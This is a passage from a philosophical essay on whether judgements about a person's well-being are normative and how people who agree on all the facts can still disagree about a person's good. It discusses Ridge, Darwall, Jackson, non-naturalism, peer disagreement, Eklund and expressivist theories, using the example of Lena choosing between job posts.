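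A circular analysis would be a problem for the claim that the theory explains what "good for" means, but it wouldn't show that the concept is non-normative. If wanting Lena's good and caring for her can be explained only in terms of each other, "good for" may be a basic normative concept.

### The investor who thinks nothing matters

Ridge takes the thought behind Darwall's depressed man much further. He separates two judgements that most philosophers treat together. "Eating less fatty food would be good for me" is about welfare, while "prudentially, I ought to eat less fatty food" is about prudence, or looking after one's long-term welfare. He agrees with Fletcher that judgements about what a person prudentially ought to do are normative, but denies that judgements about welfare are.

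Ridge's clearest example is an investor who is a nihilist about reasons. The investor grants that putting his money in a mutual fund would maximise his welfare, but asks why that, or anything else, matters. Like the philosopher J. L. Mackie, he thinks that reasons for action would have to involve a strange non-natural property, and that no such property exists. Ridge thinks the investor may be wrong but isn't confused. If the investor had instead said that he *prudentially ought* to invest, and then that there were no reasons to do anything, he would have taken back what he had just said.

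People with less extreme views can also separate welfare from prudence. A strict altruist might accept that the fund would be best for him but think that his own welfare gives him no more reason to act than a stranger's does. Ridge's most elaborate case comes from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. A man will die in six months, and until then his life will be barely worth living. Surgeons offer to divide his brain now and put each half into a healthy body, producing two people who remember his life and will live long and happily. He can't be identical to both, because they are different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. He concludes that he won't survive the operation, so refusing it would maximise his welfare. But he also agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and both people would have that. He chooses the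 operation and doesn't think that his own welfare gave him a reason to refuse.

Ridge's argument requires only that this man understands the word "welfare", which is hard to deny. However, his case and the altruist's count mainly against Fletcher, who connects a person's good with that person's own reasons. Darwall can accept both cases, because his theory connects a person's good with what someone who cares about him should want. The nihilist is a problem for Darwall as well. If there is nothing that anyone should want, then on the rational care theory nothing is good for anyone, and the investor contradicts himself when he says that the fund would be good for him.

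Fletcher or Darwall could reply that the investor is using "welfare" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call welfare. Ridge makes a similar move to explain why it sounds confused, even for someone who rejects prudence, to say "this would maximise my long-term welfare, but prudentially I ought not to do it". He says that people can use "prudentially ought" merely to describe, just as someone who sees nothing wrong with casual sex can call a person unchaste without criticising her. If so, people should be able to use "welfare" in the same way.

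We can test this reply by making the investor disagree with everyone else. Suppose he says, "People think friendship is good for us in itself, but really only pleasure is." He can't mean that people call only pleasure good for us, because he has just said that they don't. If a nihilist can say this and mean it, he is not using "good" in inverted commas. This seems to me no harder to imagine than the original monologue, though a reader who thinks the investor has forgotten his nihilism will conclude otherwise.

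### Ridge's conditional account

If the investor is making a real judgement about welfare, Ridge has to say what it is. He approaches this by listing platitudes that a person must accept in order to understand the word. An obvious candidate is that if an action would increase a person's welfare, she has a prudential reason to do it. But this would make the nihilist incompetent with the concept, so Ridge replaces it with weaker, conditional platitudes:

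- If there are any prudential reasons, then a person has a prudential reason to do what would increase her welfare.
- If there is anything that people prudentially ought to do, then a person prudentially ought to do what would maximise her welfare.
- If there are any altruistic reasons, then a person has an altruistic reason to do what would increase someone's welfare.

The investor can accept all three because he denies the part that follows the first "if". Ridge borrows the idea from the debate about whether it is a conceptual truth that killing for recreation is wrong, or only that it is wrong if anything is. Similarly, an atheist can accept that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence, without accepting that God rewards benevolence.

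Ridge uses these conditionals to distinguish two senses in which a concept can be normative. A concept is *strongly* normative if applying it to an action, feeling or belief settles whether to do, feel or believe that thing, at least when nothing counts against it. A concept is *weakly* normative if we can't analyse it without using strongly normative concepts. "Prudentially ought" is strongly normative. "Welfare" is only weakly normative. Nobody can fully understand it without understanding talk of reasons, but a person can judge that something would greatly increase his welfare without settling anything about what to do.

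Brown thinks it is a mistake to separate prudence from well-being in this way, but he says so only in passing and doesn't argue for it. Ridge's view is also further from Streumer's than it first appears. Ridge denies that someone with no concept of a reason could understand "welfare", but they could if "welfare" were like "promise".

### Does the conditional explain deep disagreement?

Ridge says that when people accept that there are prudential reasons, their debates about the nature of welfare are in effect normative debates. Whatever explains why people disagree so deeply about reasons will then also explain why they disagree about welfare and don't like to defer to others about it.

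For example, one of Lena's two friends gives her enjoyment three times as much weight as her aims, and the other weights them equally. Suppose the friend who weights them equally thinks that Lena prudentially ought to take post B, not post A. By Ridge's second conditional, if A maximised her welfare, she ought prudentially to take A. So this friend has to conclude that A doesn't maximise her welfare. The other friend can reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. The first conditional would not have been enough, because both friends agree that enjoyment gives Lena a reason to take A and that achievement gives her a reason to take B.

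The explanation succeeds for people like these. But if the concept of welfare includes conditionals about reasons, and people have to use their views about reasons to apply it, then "B would maximise Lena's welfare" can't go on the list of agreed non-evaluative facts, even though Ridge denies that welfare is normative. The friends can agree on the whole list and still disagree about her well-being, as they could on Fletcher's view. Only a purely descriptive view like Streumer's would put her well-being on the list.

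However, a conditional link to reasons can't be the whole explanation. It seems just as much a platitude that if there are any moral reasons, a person has one to keep her promises. Yet people who know exactly what was said, and in what circumstances, seldom disagree deeply about whether it was a promise. This is probably because we have other ways of recognising a promise. Ridge's other platitudes about welfare are that pleasure raises it, pain lowers it and only sentient beings have it. These don't settle how to weigh Lena's enjoyment against her aims, so people have to rely on their views about what she has reason to do. In the cases where they disagree most, then, their judgements about welfare depend mostly on the normative part of the concept.

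The explanation is harder to apply to nihilists, who think that no one has a reason to do anything. Suppose two of them disagree about whether the novelist's illusion is good for him. In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If Ridge's conditionals are read that way, both nihilists must accept them whatever welfare consists in, so the conditionals don't identify what the two disagree about. Ridge evidently has something stronger in mind. He says that an error theorist can have views about which conception of welfare would belong in the best theory of prudence, just as an atheist can have views about the morality of the New Testament.

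The comparison is imperfect, because two atheists who disagree about the New Testament can look up what it says. A better one might be two atheists arguing about whether a loving God would allow earthquakes. They have no text to consult, and may even think that God is impossible, but they can still work out what would follow if he existed. In the same way, the nihilists can argue about whether a pleasant illusion would be worth wanting for the novelist if anything were worth wanting. Their disagreement is real, but a nihilist who lost the argument would not think he had any reason to treat the novelist differently.

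## If the facts fix what is good for someone, why does agreement on them not end the dispute?

The truth of "post B would be better for Lena" seems to depend on the non-evaluative facts about her, whatever kind of judgement that sentence expresses. Suppose a second Lena lives on a distant planet, and her life matches the first Lena's in every such fact, including every wish and every pleasant evening. If a friend said that post B would be better for one Lena and worse for the other, we would ask what else was different about them, and the friend couldn't reply that nothing was.

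This is the claim of supervenience, and a formula makes it precise. Let *N* be all the non-evaluative facts about a life, and let *W* be how well that life goes for the person living it. If two lives have the same *N*, they have the same *W*. In other words, *W* is a function of *N*:

*W* = *f*(*N*)

Here *f* is a rule that assigns one level of well-being to each possible set of facts. *N* has to include more than what goes on inside a person. Two novelists might have the same experiences even if one has sold 10,000 copies and the other only 12, and someone who thinks having readers matters would deny that their lives must go equally well.

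Lena's two friends can both accept supervenience. Let *e* be her enjoyment and *a* the number of aims she achieves. One friend's rule is *W* = 3*e* + *a*, and the other's is *W* = *e* + *a*. Each rule gives identical lives identical scores, which is all that supervenience requires, but the two rules rank the posts differently. If there were only ten possible lives, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank them from best to worst without ties. Supervenience is compatible with all of them, including those that put the most agonising life at the top.

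It doesn't even guarantee that one of the rules is correct. If error theorists are right, no life is better or worse than any other for the person living it, so it is trivially true that no two identical lives differ in well-being. People who say that the facts fix what is good for someone usually also mean that *W* depends on *N* in one particular way. Lena's friends disagree about which way. Realists think there is an answer, but they disagree about what kind of truth it is and how anyone could discover it.

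### One fact under two descriptions

A naturalist realist can treat the correct rule as a statement of what well-being is, much as "water is H₂O" is a statement of what water is. She might hold that being good for someone is fulfilling their desires, but that this is not true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* calls naturalists of this kind synthetic, and contrasts them with analytic naturalists, who think the link between the evaluative and the natural comes from the meanings of words. The best-known synthetic naturalists are the Cornell realists, who include Boyd and Brink.

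If being good for someone is the same thing as satisfying their desires, as the desire theorist claims, then the hedonist is like the chemists who thought water was an element. Those chemists understood the word "water" but were wrong about what water is.

The hedonist and the desire theorist both accept that post B would fulfil more of Lena's desires. If, as the desire theorist claims, this is the same fact as B's being better for her, then they already agree on the fact they are arguing about. The hedonist accepts that fact when it is described in terms of Lena's desires but rejects it when it is described in terms of what is better for her.

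Philosophers of mind have a similar puzzle. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Many physicalists reply that she has gained a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics* (Yetter-Chappell and Chappell 2012) examines whether a moral version of this argument would pose a problem for naturalists. A naturalist about well-being could say that the hedonist, like Mary in her room, knows the fact but doesn't yet recognise it under another concept.

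Experiments revealed the chemists' error, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would reveal the hedonist's. Fletcher points out that anyone who proposes such an identity has to defend it, which is difficult because people disagree so widely about well-being. The evidence would presumably be our judgments about cases like the experience machine, and hedonists and desire theorists have argued over those cases for decades. Naturalism therefore gives Lena's friends a reason to think that at most one of them is right, but no new way to find out which.

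Fletcher points out that an evaluative fact can have descriptive grounds. This applies to the claim that post B is better for Lena *because* it fulfils her desires. A stronger claim is that being better for her *just is* fulfilling her desires, but he thinks that even this identity wouldn't make the judgement non-normative without further argument.

Darwall seems to leave room for such an identity. According to Rosati (2007), he told her by email that the "ought" in his theory of welfare could turn out to be a natural property of the kind Cornell realists describe. He denies only that anyone could define it in natural terms. He can therefore hold that the concept of a person's good is normative while allowing that the property is natural.

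### Jackson's deduction

Jackson himself thinks the connection between the descriptive and the evaluative is closer than this. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, he argues that someone with a complete enough description of the world could in principle deduce the ethical truths without further observation. His examples are moral, but the argument carries over to well-being. If it works, Lena's friends already have the facts they need to settle which post is better for her, but haven't finished working it out.

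The argument begins with supervenience. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, start from the claim that any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. Applied to the sentence "Lena's life goes well", their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Collect every possible world in which the sentence is true.
2. Describe each of these worlds completely in non-evaluative words. Call the descriptions D₁, D₂ and so on.
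3. Join the descriptions with "or" to make one enormous sentence, D.
4. If Lena's life goes well, the actual world is one of those collected, so D is true.
5. If D is true, the actual world matches one of those collected in every descriptive respect. By supervenience, Lena's life goes well in it too.

"Lena's life goes well" and D are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds. Jackson and Pettit think this is a very strong case, though not a proof, that ethical properties are descriptive properties.

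The step from matching sentences to a single property requires a further premise, that two different properties can't belong to exactly the same things in every possible world. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* describes a stand-off over this premise. Critics offer counterexamples, such as having three equal sides and having three equal angles, which always go together in triangles but seem to be different properties. Jackson replies that these are one property with two names, and that counting every such pair as two would give us absurdly many properties. Suikkanen concludes that the argument doesn't by itself give people who think moral properties are not natural ones any new reason to doubt their view.

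Even if the premise is true, steps 1 to 5 don't help Lena's friends settle their dispute. To carry out step 1, they have to know in which worlds Lena's life goes well. The friend who weights enjoyment heavily would collect a different set of worlds from the other friend, and each could then follow the remaining steps without a mistake. The argument shows that if there are truths about Lena's good, some descriptive sentence matches them, but it doesn't identify that sentence.

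Jackson relies here on a theory of meaning. He and Pettit argue in *Moral Functionalism* that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the opinions ordinary people share about what is right, what is fair and how the two are connected. On this view, an act is right if it has whatever property plays the rightness role in folk morality. Since people are still arguing about morality, Jackson refers to *mature* folk morality, the theory they would reach after enough debate and critical reflection.

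We could do the same for "good for". We would collect platitudes about it, for example that pleasure makes a life go better, that friends want each other's good, and that self-sacrifice leaves a person worse off. We would improve these through debate, then look for the property that fits them best. A complete description of the world would include how that debate would go, so someone who had the description and understood the words could work out which post was better for Lena.

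This also explains why the question seems open to us. Jackson thinks the deduction from description to ethics is "a clear case of an unobvious a priori or conceptual entailment" (quoted by Nuccetelli and Seay in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*). Lena's friends would then be like two people who disagree about whether 221 is prime, one of whom has made a mistake that thinking alone could correct.

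### When is a debate mature?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo objects that Jackson can't describe the end of the debate in purely descriptive terms. Suppose that by 2100 a century of clever advertising has persuaded everyone that only expensive possessions are good for people, and they have stopped arguing about it. Lena's friends would think people had reached the wrong conclusion, and wouldn't treat the agreement as information about what is good for her. Yablo makes the corresponding point about morality in *Red, Bitter, Best*. He argues that we defer at most to what people would think if they developed their views carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everyone, not to whatever opinion comes along.

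"Reasonably" is an evaluative word, so Jackson has to analyse it too. By his method, it would refer to whatever plays the reasonableness role in our mature theory of reasons, which is the theory we would reach by developing our present one in the most reasonable way. We would therefore need to know what was reasonable before we could use the definition to find out. Yablo allows that "reasonable" might stand for some descriptive property, but only someone who already knew which property it was could use Jackson's instructions to identify it. The evaluative truths would then not follow from descriptive information alone.

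The debate might also never converge. Jackson thinks ordinary morality includes a commitment to convergence, since otherwise people wouldn't bother to argue. Yablo replies that hoping for agreement is enough. If two groups ended up with different mature theories, Jackson would have to say they meant different things by "right". Yablo thinks we accept that explanation only as a last resort, because people who have to decide together how to act can't let each other opt out of the argument so easily.

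Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises a related problem for Jackson's assumption that exactly one set of properties fits folk morality. If the theory is loose enough that some set is sure to fit it, several might. In Lena's case, the platitudes that more enjoyment and more achievement each make a life go better, other things being equal, are true on both friends' rules, and would be true on any rule that gave both positive weight. Unless the mature theory included something much more precise, "better for Lena" might have no single meaning that decided between the posts, and neither friend would be mistaken.

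Jackson could insist that once we have the mature theory and some property fits it perfectly, it makes no sense to ask whether that property is really rightness. Yablo thinks it would always make sense to ask. We want to allow that a dissident could persuade us that we have all been wrong, and she couldn't do that if we had tied the word "right" so tightly to a property that she counted as misusing it. The same seems true of well-being. A reformer who argued in 2100 that friendship was good for people would be disagreeing with the advertisers' children, and they could come to see that she was right.

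Nuccetelli and Seay argue that people have some authority about what their own concepts contain. If a speaker compares what she means by "right" with what she means by "maximises pleasure" and finds a difference, her judgement deserves some trust, although it could be mistaken. They offer this as a reason to doubt Jackson's view, not as a refutation. The argument is weaker against the kind of definition Jackson expects, which is too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Yablo's circle is a more serious difficulty, because a more complicated definition doesn't avoid it.

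### A further fact

Non-naturalist realists, such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch, think the evaluative truth is a further fact, not one of the agreed facts under another name. Suikkanen illustrates the view with a story in which God makes all the objects in the world and gives them all their natural properties. On the non-naturalist view, nothing is right or wrong until God also adds the moral properties and the laws that connect them to the natural ones.

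Lena's two friends know all the non-evaluative facts, *N*, but disagree about *f* in the formula. For a non-naturalist, the correct *f* is a further truth about the world that *N* doesn't include, so the friends never agreed on all the facts. Their dispute is then no more mysterious in structure than any other dispute between people who agree on some of the relevant facts and disagree about the rest.

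Enoch treats well-being like morality here, although a philosopher could accept this about morality and still hope that well-being was less mysterious, since it seems so close to ordinary facts about pleasure and desire. Fletcher quotes him giving "that pain is pro-tanto bad for the person whose pain it is" as a typical normative claim, like claims about what someone has reason to do. (*Pro tanto* means "as far as it goes".) Donald Regan, who doubts that we need the notion of "good for", argues that it would be just as hard to explain as Moore's plain goodness. Rosati thinks it is too early to say, because we don't yet know what being good for someone is.

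Supervenience is harder to explain on this view than on the naturalist's. If being good for Lena just is fulfilling her desires, then two identical Lenas must be equally well off. But if her well-being is something God has to add, it isn't clear why God couldn't add a good life to one Lena and a bad life to the other. Non-naturalists agree that this is impossible, so they have to explain why two people can't differ in well-being without also differing in some non-evaluative property, even though the two kinds of property are quite different. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, concludes that they have few attractive ways to do so.

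The other difficulty is how Lena's friends could know *f*. They can't discover it by observing her, because everything they could observe belongs to *N*, which they already agree on. So if either of them knows *f*, it must be by some kind of reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* presents a regress argument for this, drawn from the work of A. C. Ewing. Nobody has a conclusive proof of an ethical claim from non-ethical ones, so people defend ethical claims with other ethical claims. Since this can't go on forever, they must know some ethical claims without proof or know none at all.

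Suppose the friend who prefers post A says that enjoyment counts for more than achievement. When asked why, she says that an achievement nobody enjoys is worth very little to the person who achieves it. If asked why again, she may say that this is obvious when she thinks about it. The argument is compatible with her being right to stop there, but the other friend's reasons end in a different claim.

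Enoch begins his own defence by arguing that when we deliberate, we are trying to find out what we have reason to do, and that we couldn't do this sincerely if we thought there was nothing to find. This might justify Lena's friends in believing that there is a correct rule, but it doesn't help them choose between 3*e* + *a* and *e* + *a*.

### How much should an informed opponent count?

If each friend's reasons end in a claim that seems obvious to her but not to the other, that difference might be a reason for doubt. Philosophers of disagreement often discuss David Christensen's example of two people who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45, though they read the same bill and have been equally reliable in the past. It would be unreasonable for either of them to stay as confident as before just because the answer was hers.

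The reasoning is simple to state with a question that has two possible answers, such as which post is better for Lena. Suppose each friend gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They disagree, so one is right and the other is wrong. The chance that the first is the one who is right is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

If the first friend were right 90 per cent of the time, the probability that she is right in this dispute would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. She should still be less confident than she was before she heard the other friend's opinion.

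Some philosophers, such as Adam Elga, hold that we should give the view of someone we regard as equally reliable the same weight as our own. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, think that the quality of each person's reasoning also matters. If one diner added up correctly and the other didn't, the bill supports the first diner's answer, and she doesn't have to ignore that just because the other made a mistake.

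The restaurant example is easier than Lena's because we can check a person's arithmetic with a calculator and build up a record of how often she is right. Nobody has such a record for judgements about well-being. The desire theorist has to use her own opinions about what is good for people to estimate how often the hedonist is right, and by those opinions the hedonist is often wrong. Elga makes a similar point about moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side has to regard the other as equally reliable about it.

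But the hedonist can dismiss the desire theorist in the same way, and both know this. Nor can either say that the other is missing some of the facts about Lena, which is the most common reason for discounting an opponent. It seems that both should lose some confidence, and more on some points than on others. Someone who thinks enjoyment deserves exactly three times the weight of achievement should have very little confidence in that figure, since thoughtful people who know just as much would choose others. She has much less reason to doubt that agony is bad for Lena, because hardly anyone who has thought about it denies this.

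### Two communities that both speak truly

On realism as described so far, at most one of two people who rank Lena's posts differently is right. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund (2026) describes how two opposed groups could both be right and still be at odds. He asks us to imagine a community whose word "ought*" guides their actions just as "ought" guides ours but refers to a different property. It may then be true that a person ought to do one thing and also true that she ought* to do another.

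He writes about "ought", but Fletcher's two communities provide a similar case for well-being. On a causal theory of reference, the first community's word "good" refers to a property connected with pleasure, and the second's word "good*" refers to a different property, connected with the development of capacities. Giving up her training is therefore both good and bad* for the young musician. Each community has its own function from the facts, *W* = *f*(*N*) and *W\** = *f\**(*N*), and neither is mistaken about its own function.

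The musician's mother could know all this and still have to decide whether to hope that her daughter stops. She might look for a reason to care about what is good rather than what is good*. She may find one, but there will also be a reason* to care about what is good*. Eklund borrows the phrase "alarming symmetry" for this. Any evaluative word she uses to decide between them will have a counterpart in the other community that supports caring about what is good*.

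Whether this is a problem depends on which kind of realism one holds. Eklund distinguishes mere realism, the view that some evaluative claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, from ardent realism, which adds that reality itself somehow favours some ways of acting over others. A mere realist can simply accept that both communities' claims are true. An ardent realist needs to show that one community's concepts are privileged, and it is hard to say what "privileged" could mean here without using one community's concepts or the other's.

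Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends something like mere realism. Sharon Street had argued that if two communities' evaluative words referred to different properties, no independent standard would determine whose sense of "good" was better. Williamson replied that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths, and that one community's distinction might be more natural than the other's, in the way that "electron" marks a more natural division than "electron or teapot" does.

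In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) accepts that this kind of realism is true, and even "cheap", but argues that it leaves questions like the mother's open. He uses an example of Eklund's to argue that naturalness doesn't help. Suppose two communities call different foods "tasty", and one community's word happens to apply to just the foods that contain a certain chemical element. That community's word marks the more natural distinction, but nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. Similarly, if pleasure turned out to be a single process in the brain and the development of capacities a jumble of unrelated ones, this would give the mother no reason to want pleasure for her daughter instead.

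Someone might reply that there is no gap to fill, because knowing what is good for a person one loves just is having settled what to want for her. Clarke-Doane says this reply can be read in two ways. If "settled" describes a fact about how knowledge relates to wanting, the other community will have its own relation of settling*, and the question arises again. If it expresses a commitment to want what is good, then that commitment, rather than any further knowledge, closes the question.

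A realist could try to avoid the problem by denying that the two words refer to different properties. If all words that people use to decide what to want for those they love must refer to the same property, the communities are talking about the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong about the musician. This fits the intuition that they disagree about what is good for her. But Eklund finds it mysterious how a word's practical role could pick out a particular property. He also thinks that if the role were specific enough to do so, we could imagine people whose words had slightly different roles. One community might have a word for what to want for people they admire, but no word for what to want for people they love.

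Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about which concepts to use, though there seems to be one. That is easier to accept in the abstract than in the mother's position, since she will want something for her daughter whether or not there is such a question. He also mentions, without endorsing it, the possibility that once she knows what is good for her daughter and what is good*, the question of what to want might be real but not factual. She would then answer it by coming to want one thing or the other, rather than by learning more.

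## What are people disagreeing about if there is no independent fact about a person's good?

If the musician's mother decides what to want for her daughter by coming to want it, then someone else could come to want the opposite without getting any fact wrong, and their desires would still conflict. In the 1930s and 1940s the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson built a theory of ethics around conflicts of this kind, and today's expressivists about well-being start from a similar theory.

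### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson thought that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their desires, plans or feelings can't all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one of them must also want to remove the conflict. His simplest example of disagreement in attitude is two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet, which they can disagree about without either being wrong about any restaurant.

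Suppose Lena asks two friends whether she should take post A or post B. One thinks her colleagues in B would be unfriendly, and the other thinks they would be pleasant. This is a disagreement in belief, and Lena could settle it by spending a day there. Now suppose the friends agree about the colleagues, how much she would enjoy each post and how many of her aims she would achieve in each, but one hopes she takes A and the other hopes she takes B. This is a disagreement in attitude, and she could not settle it by spending a day in either office.

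Stevenson thought ethical disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union and a company argue about wages, they may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, but the union also wants higher wages and the company doesn't. According to Oxford University Press's summary of one of his essays, the attitudes predominate because they determine which beliefs are relevant and whether the dispute is over. People might therefore agree on all the facts and still have an ethical dispute. Stevenson concluded that some of these disputes may have no rational resolution.

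He thought people in such disputes could do more than shout at each other. One friend might describe what it is like to reach fifty after giving up most of one's goals, and the other might find that her hopes for Lena had changed. Both may even want that change.

On Stevenson's view, when the first friend says "A is better for her", she is expressing her hope that Lena takes A, and the second friend opposes it by expressing a different hope. If the first friend were instead reporting that she has this hope, the second could reply "Yes, you do hope that", and they would agree.

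But people can have opposing hopes for Lena without disagreeing about her good. One friend might agree that post A would be better for her but want her to take post B because it is near his house. People can also disagree about her good while hoping for the same thing. A rival who wishes Lena ill might hope she takes A because he thinks it would be worse for her, while a friend hopes she takes it because he thinks it would be better for her. An expressivist therefore has to say which attitudes a judgement about someone's good expresses.

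### Why expressivists need an account of well-being

Brown begins with reasons for being an expressivist about morality. One is Simon Blackburn's argument that whatever fact a person learns, they still face the question of what to do about it, and that evaluative discussion is discussion of that question. Brown thinks that discussion of a person's good also settles what to do. He quotes Peter Railton's remark that someone who spoke earnestly to others about their own good, and was puzzled when they took this as a recommendation, would not fully understand what he was saying.

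Another reason is that people who apply "wrong" by completely different criteria still seem to disagree. Expressivists explain this by saying that their disagreement is practical. People disagree about well-being in the same way, as when Socrates and Polus argue in Plato's *Gorgias* about whether someone who does wrong is worse off than someone who suffers it. Anyone who accepts expressivism about morality because of these arguments should probably accept it about well-being too. Brown assumes here that judgements about well-being are normative, so this reasoning won't persuade a philosopher who thinks they are purely descriptive.

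A realist can easily distinguish "B would be better for Lena" from "Lena has a duty to take B", because the two judgements are about different facts. Expressivists can't say this, so they have to find the difference in the attitudes that the judgements express. Brown argues that three of the best-known expressivist theories don't yet do so.

- For Blackburn, to value something is to have a settled disposition to live and argue in a certain way and to resist changing it. Moral values also involve approving of people who share them and disapproving of people who don't. This separates moral values from others, but it doesn't separate a concern for someone's good from, say, a love of Gothic churches.
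- Ridge defended a form of expressivism in 2014. On that theory, an evaluative judgement combines a practical stance, which accepts some standards of reasoning and rejects others, with a belief about how the accepted standards rank something. He could say that judgements about Lena's good use the standards that concern her well-being, but he would then have to identify those standards without mentioning well-being.
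- Allan Gibbard thinks that to make a normative judgement is to accept norms, which is like planning for real and imaginary situations. Moral judgements concern when to feel guilt and anger. To think that a man's lie was wrong is, roughly, to accept norms that call for him to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. Gibbard has no corresponding account of well-being.

### What to want for someone in so far as one cares for them

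Brown models his answer on Gibbard's account of morality. Gibbard identifies moral judgements by the feelings they concern, guilt and anger, and Brown identifies judgements about a person's good in a similar way, using Darwall's rational care theory. On his account, to judge post B better for Lena is to judge it rational to want B for her in so far as one cares for her. The word "rational" expresses whatever basic attitude the expressivist already uses to explain normative judgements. Gibbard can say it expresses the acceptance of norms, and Blackburn can say it expresses a value.

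Brown's example is a hedonist and an ascetic who disagree about an important decision facing a friend. The hedonist thinks the path with the most pleasure would be best for the friend, and the ascetic thinks the path that renounces pleasure would be. They accept different norms about what to want for people one cares about, so they want different things for the friend. Both act out of care, and both would say they want what is good for the friend.

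This account gives the right results for Lena's neighbour and her rival. The neighbour wants her to take post B for his own convenience, but he can accept that anyone who cares for her should want her to take A. The rival has a view about what someone who cares for Lena should want for her, but he doesn't care for her, so he wants the opposite. He and the friend both hope she takes A, but they disagree because they accept different norms for caring.

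Expressivists also have to explain attitudes other than judgement. Lena's father may hope or fear that B is better for her without having made up his mind, and expressivists who have explained what it is to *judge* that B is better haven't yet explained what it is to hope or fear it. Philosophers call this the many attitudes problem. Brown adopts a solution from Bob Beddor and Derek Baker, according to which such attitudes get their content from their causal connections to judgements. He uses it to explain the desire for Lena's good, and thinks expressivists can explain hopes and fears similarly.

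Beddor proposes that judgements about well-being differ from other normative judgements in expressing a special kind of approval or disapproval. Brown replies that each of Beddor's descriptions of this attitude already mentions well-being, such as "disapproval based on a desire for someone's well-being". Brown's own account escapes this objection only if he can describe care without mentioning well-being.

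### How attitudes can conflict

If judgements about well-being are more like desires than beliefs, it is puzzling that people who make different ones disagree. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, raise this puzzle about ethical and other normative judgements in general. Two people with raffle tickets both want to win, and they can't both win, but they don't disagree about anything.

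Stevenson's condition that someone must want to bring the attitudes into line may exclude the raffle, but it also seems to exclude some real disagreements. Suppose one biographer thinks Keats's short life was a good one for him, and another, writing fifty years later in another country, thinks it was a bad one. They disagree even if neither has heard of the other, and nothing either of them wants can affect Keats.

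Brown's account does better here because norms are general. One of Lena's friends accepts a norm that calls for everyone who cares about her to prefer post A for her. The other accepts a norm that calls for the same people to prefer post B, and nobody could follow both norms. The raffle players, by contrast, can both accept that each player may hope to win. Since norms can apply to imaginary and past situations, the two biographers can accept conflicting norms about what to want for someone like Keats.

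A critic might say that this shows only that one person couldn't consistently accept both norms. If one person plans to be in Leeds at noon and another plans to be in London, nobody could carry out both plans, yet the two people don't disagree. The friends' case differs because each friend's norm also applies to the other. By accepting her norm, she takes a view about what he should want for Lena, and he rejects that view.

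The critic may still think that this is only a clash of wills, as when two officers give the same soldier opposite orders. The expressivist can reply that the friends offer each other considerations, expect to be moved by good ones, and sometimes change their minds. Brown also suggests that people have such a practice because those who live together need to coordinate how they care for one another. For example, two parents who want opposite things for a child have a problem even if neither has a false belief. He admits that his account of how the practice developed is somewhat speculative.

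### How an expressivist can call someone mistaken

Expressivists can still call judgements about a person's good "true" or "false". Many accept deflationism about truth, on which "It is true that A is better for Lena" means much the same as "A is better for Lena". So the friend who prefers A can disagree with the other friend by calling his judgement false, without claiming that he has misdescribed a fact that exists independently of everyone's attitudes.

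She will find it harder to make sense of the thought that she herself might be mistaken. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that deflationism doesn't help, because it only gives her a new way to repeat what she already thinks. Blackburn suggests that she can think about how people come to have bad opinions. She admires people who are informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent, and she can wonder whether she would change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

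Lena's friends have all the information about her, but they may lack the other qualities. The friend who gives enjoyment three times as much weight as achievement may never have imagined what it is like to abandon something one cares about. Or she may use different weights for her own children and be unable to explain why. An expressivist can therefore think that someone who knows all the facts is mistaken about Lena's good.

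Andy Egan objects that Blackburn's proposal makes an expressivist too sure of herself. Suppose her judgement that A is better would survive every improvement. Then she can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken. But she can still think the other friend is mistaken in judging that B is better, even if his judgement would survive every improvement by *his* standards. She seems immune to a kind of error that other people can make, just because she is herself. Egan calls this "unpardonably smug", a phrase he takes from Blackburn.

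Some expressivists accept the asymmetry. Bex-Priestley thinks they cannot say everything that realists can and, as Gamester reports, argues that they should embrace the "smugness" because it helps to rule out radical scepticism about morality. Gamester thinks this is reasonable when the other person's outlook really is worse, for example because he is less imaginative or less coherent. But someone who regards the other person's outlook as no worse than her own has no good reason to think that only he could be wrong in this way.

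Gamester therefore counts everyone's reasonable outlook equally. Each person can revise their outlook step by step, making each change an improvement by the standards they hold at that point. A judgement is determinately correct if this process leads to it from every reasonable starting point, and determinately incorrect if the process always leads to its denial. If reasonable outlooks lead to opposite judgements, neither judgement is determinately correct. Which outlooks are reasonable is itself an evaluative question, so a person can be wrong about that too.

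Suppose that both of Lena's friends would still give enjoyment and achieving aims the same weights however much their outlooks improved, and that theirs are the only reasonable outlooks. Suppose also that there is a third post, C, in which she would enjoy herself as much as in A and achieve as many aims as in B.

| Weight of enjoyment to aims | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 28 | 25 | 31 |
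| 1 to 1 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

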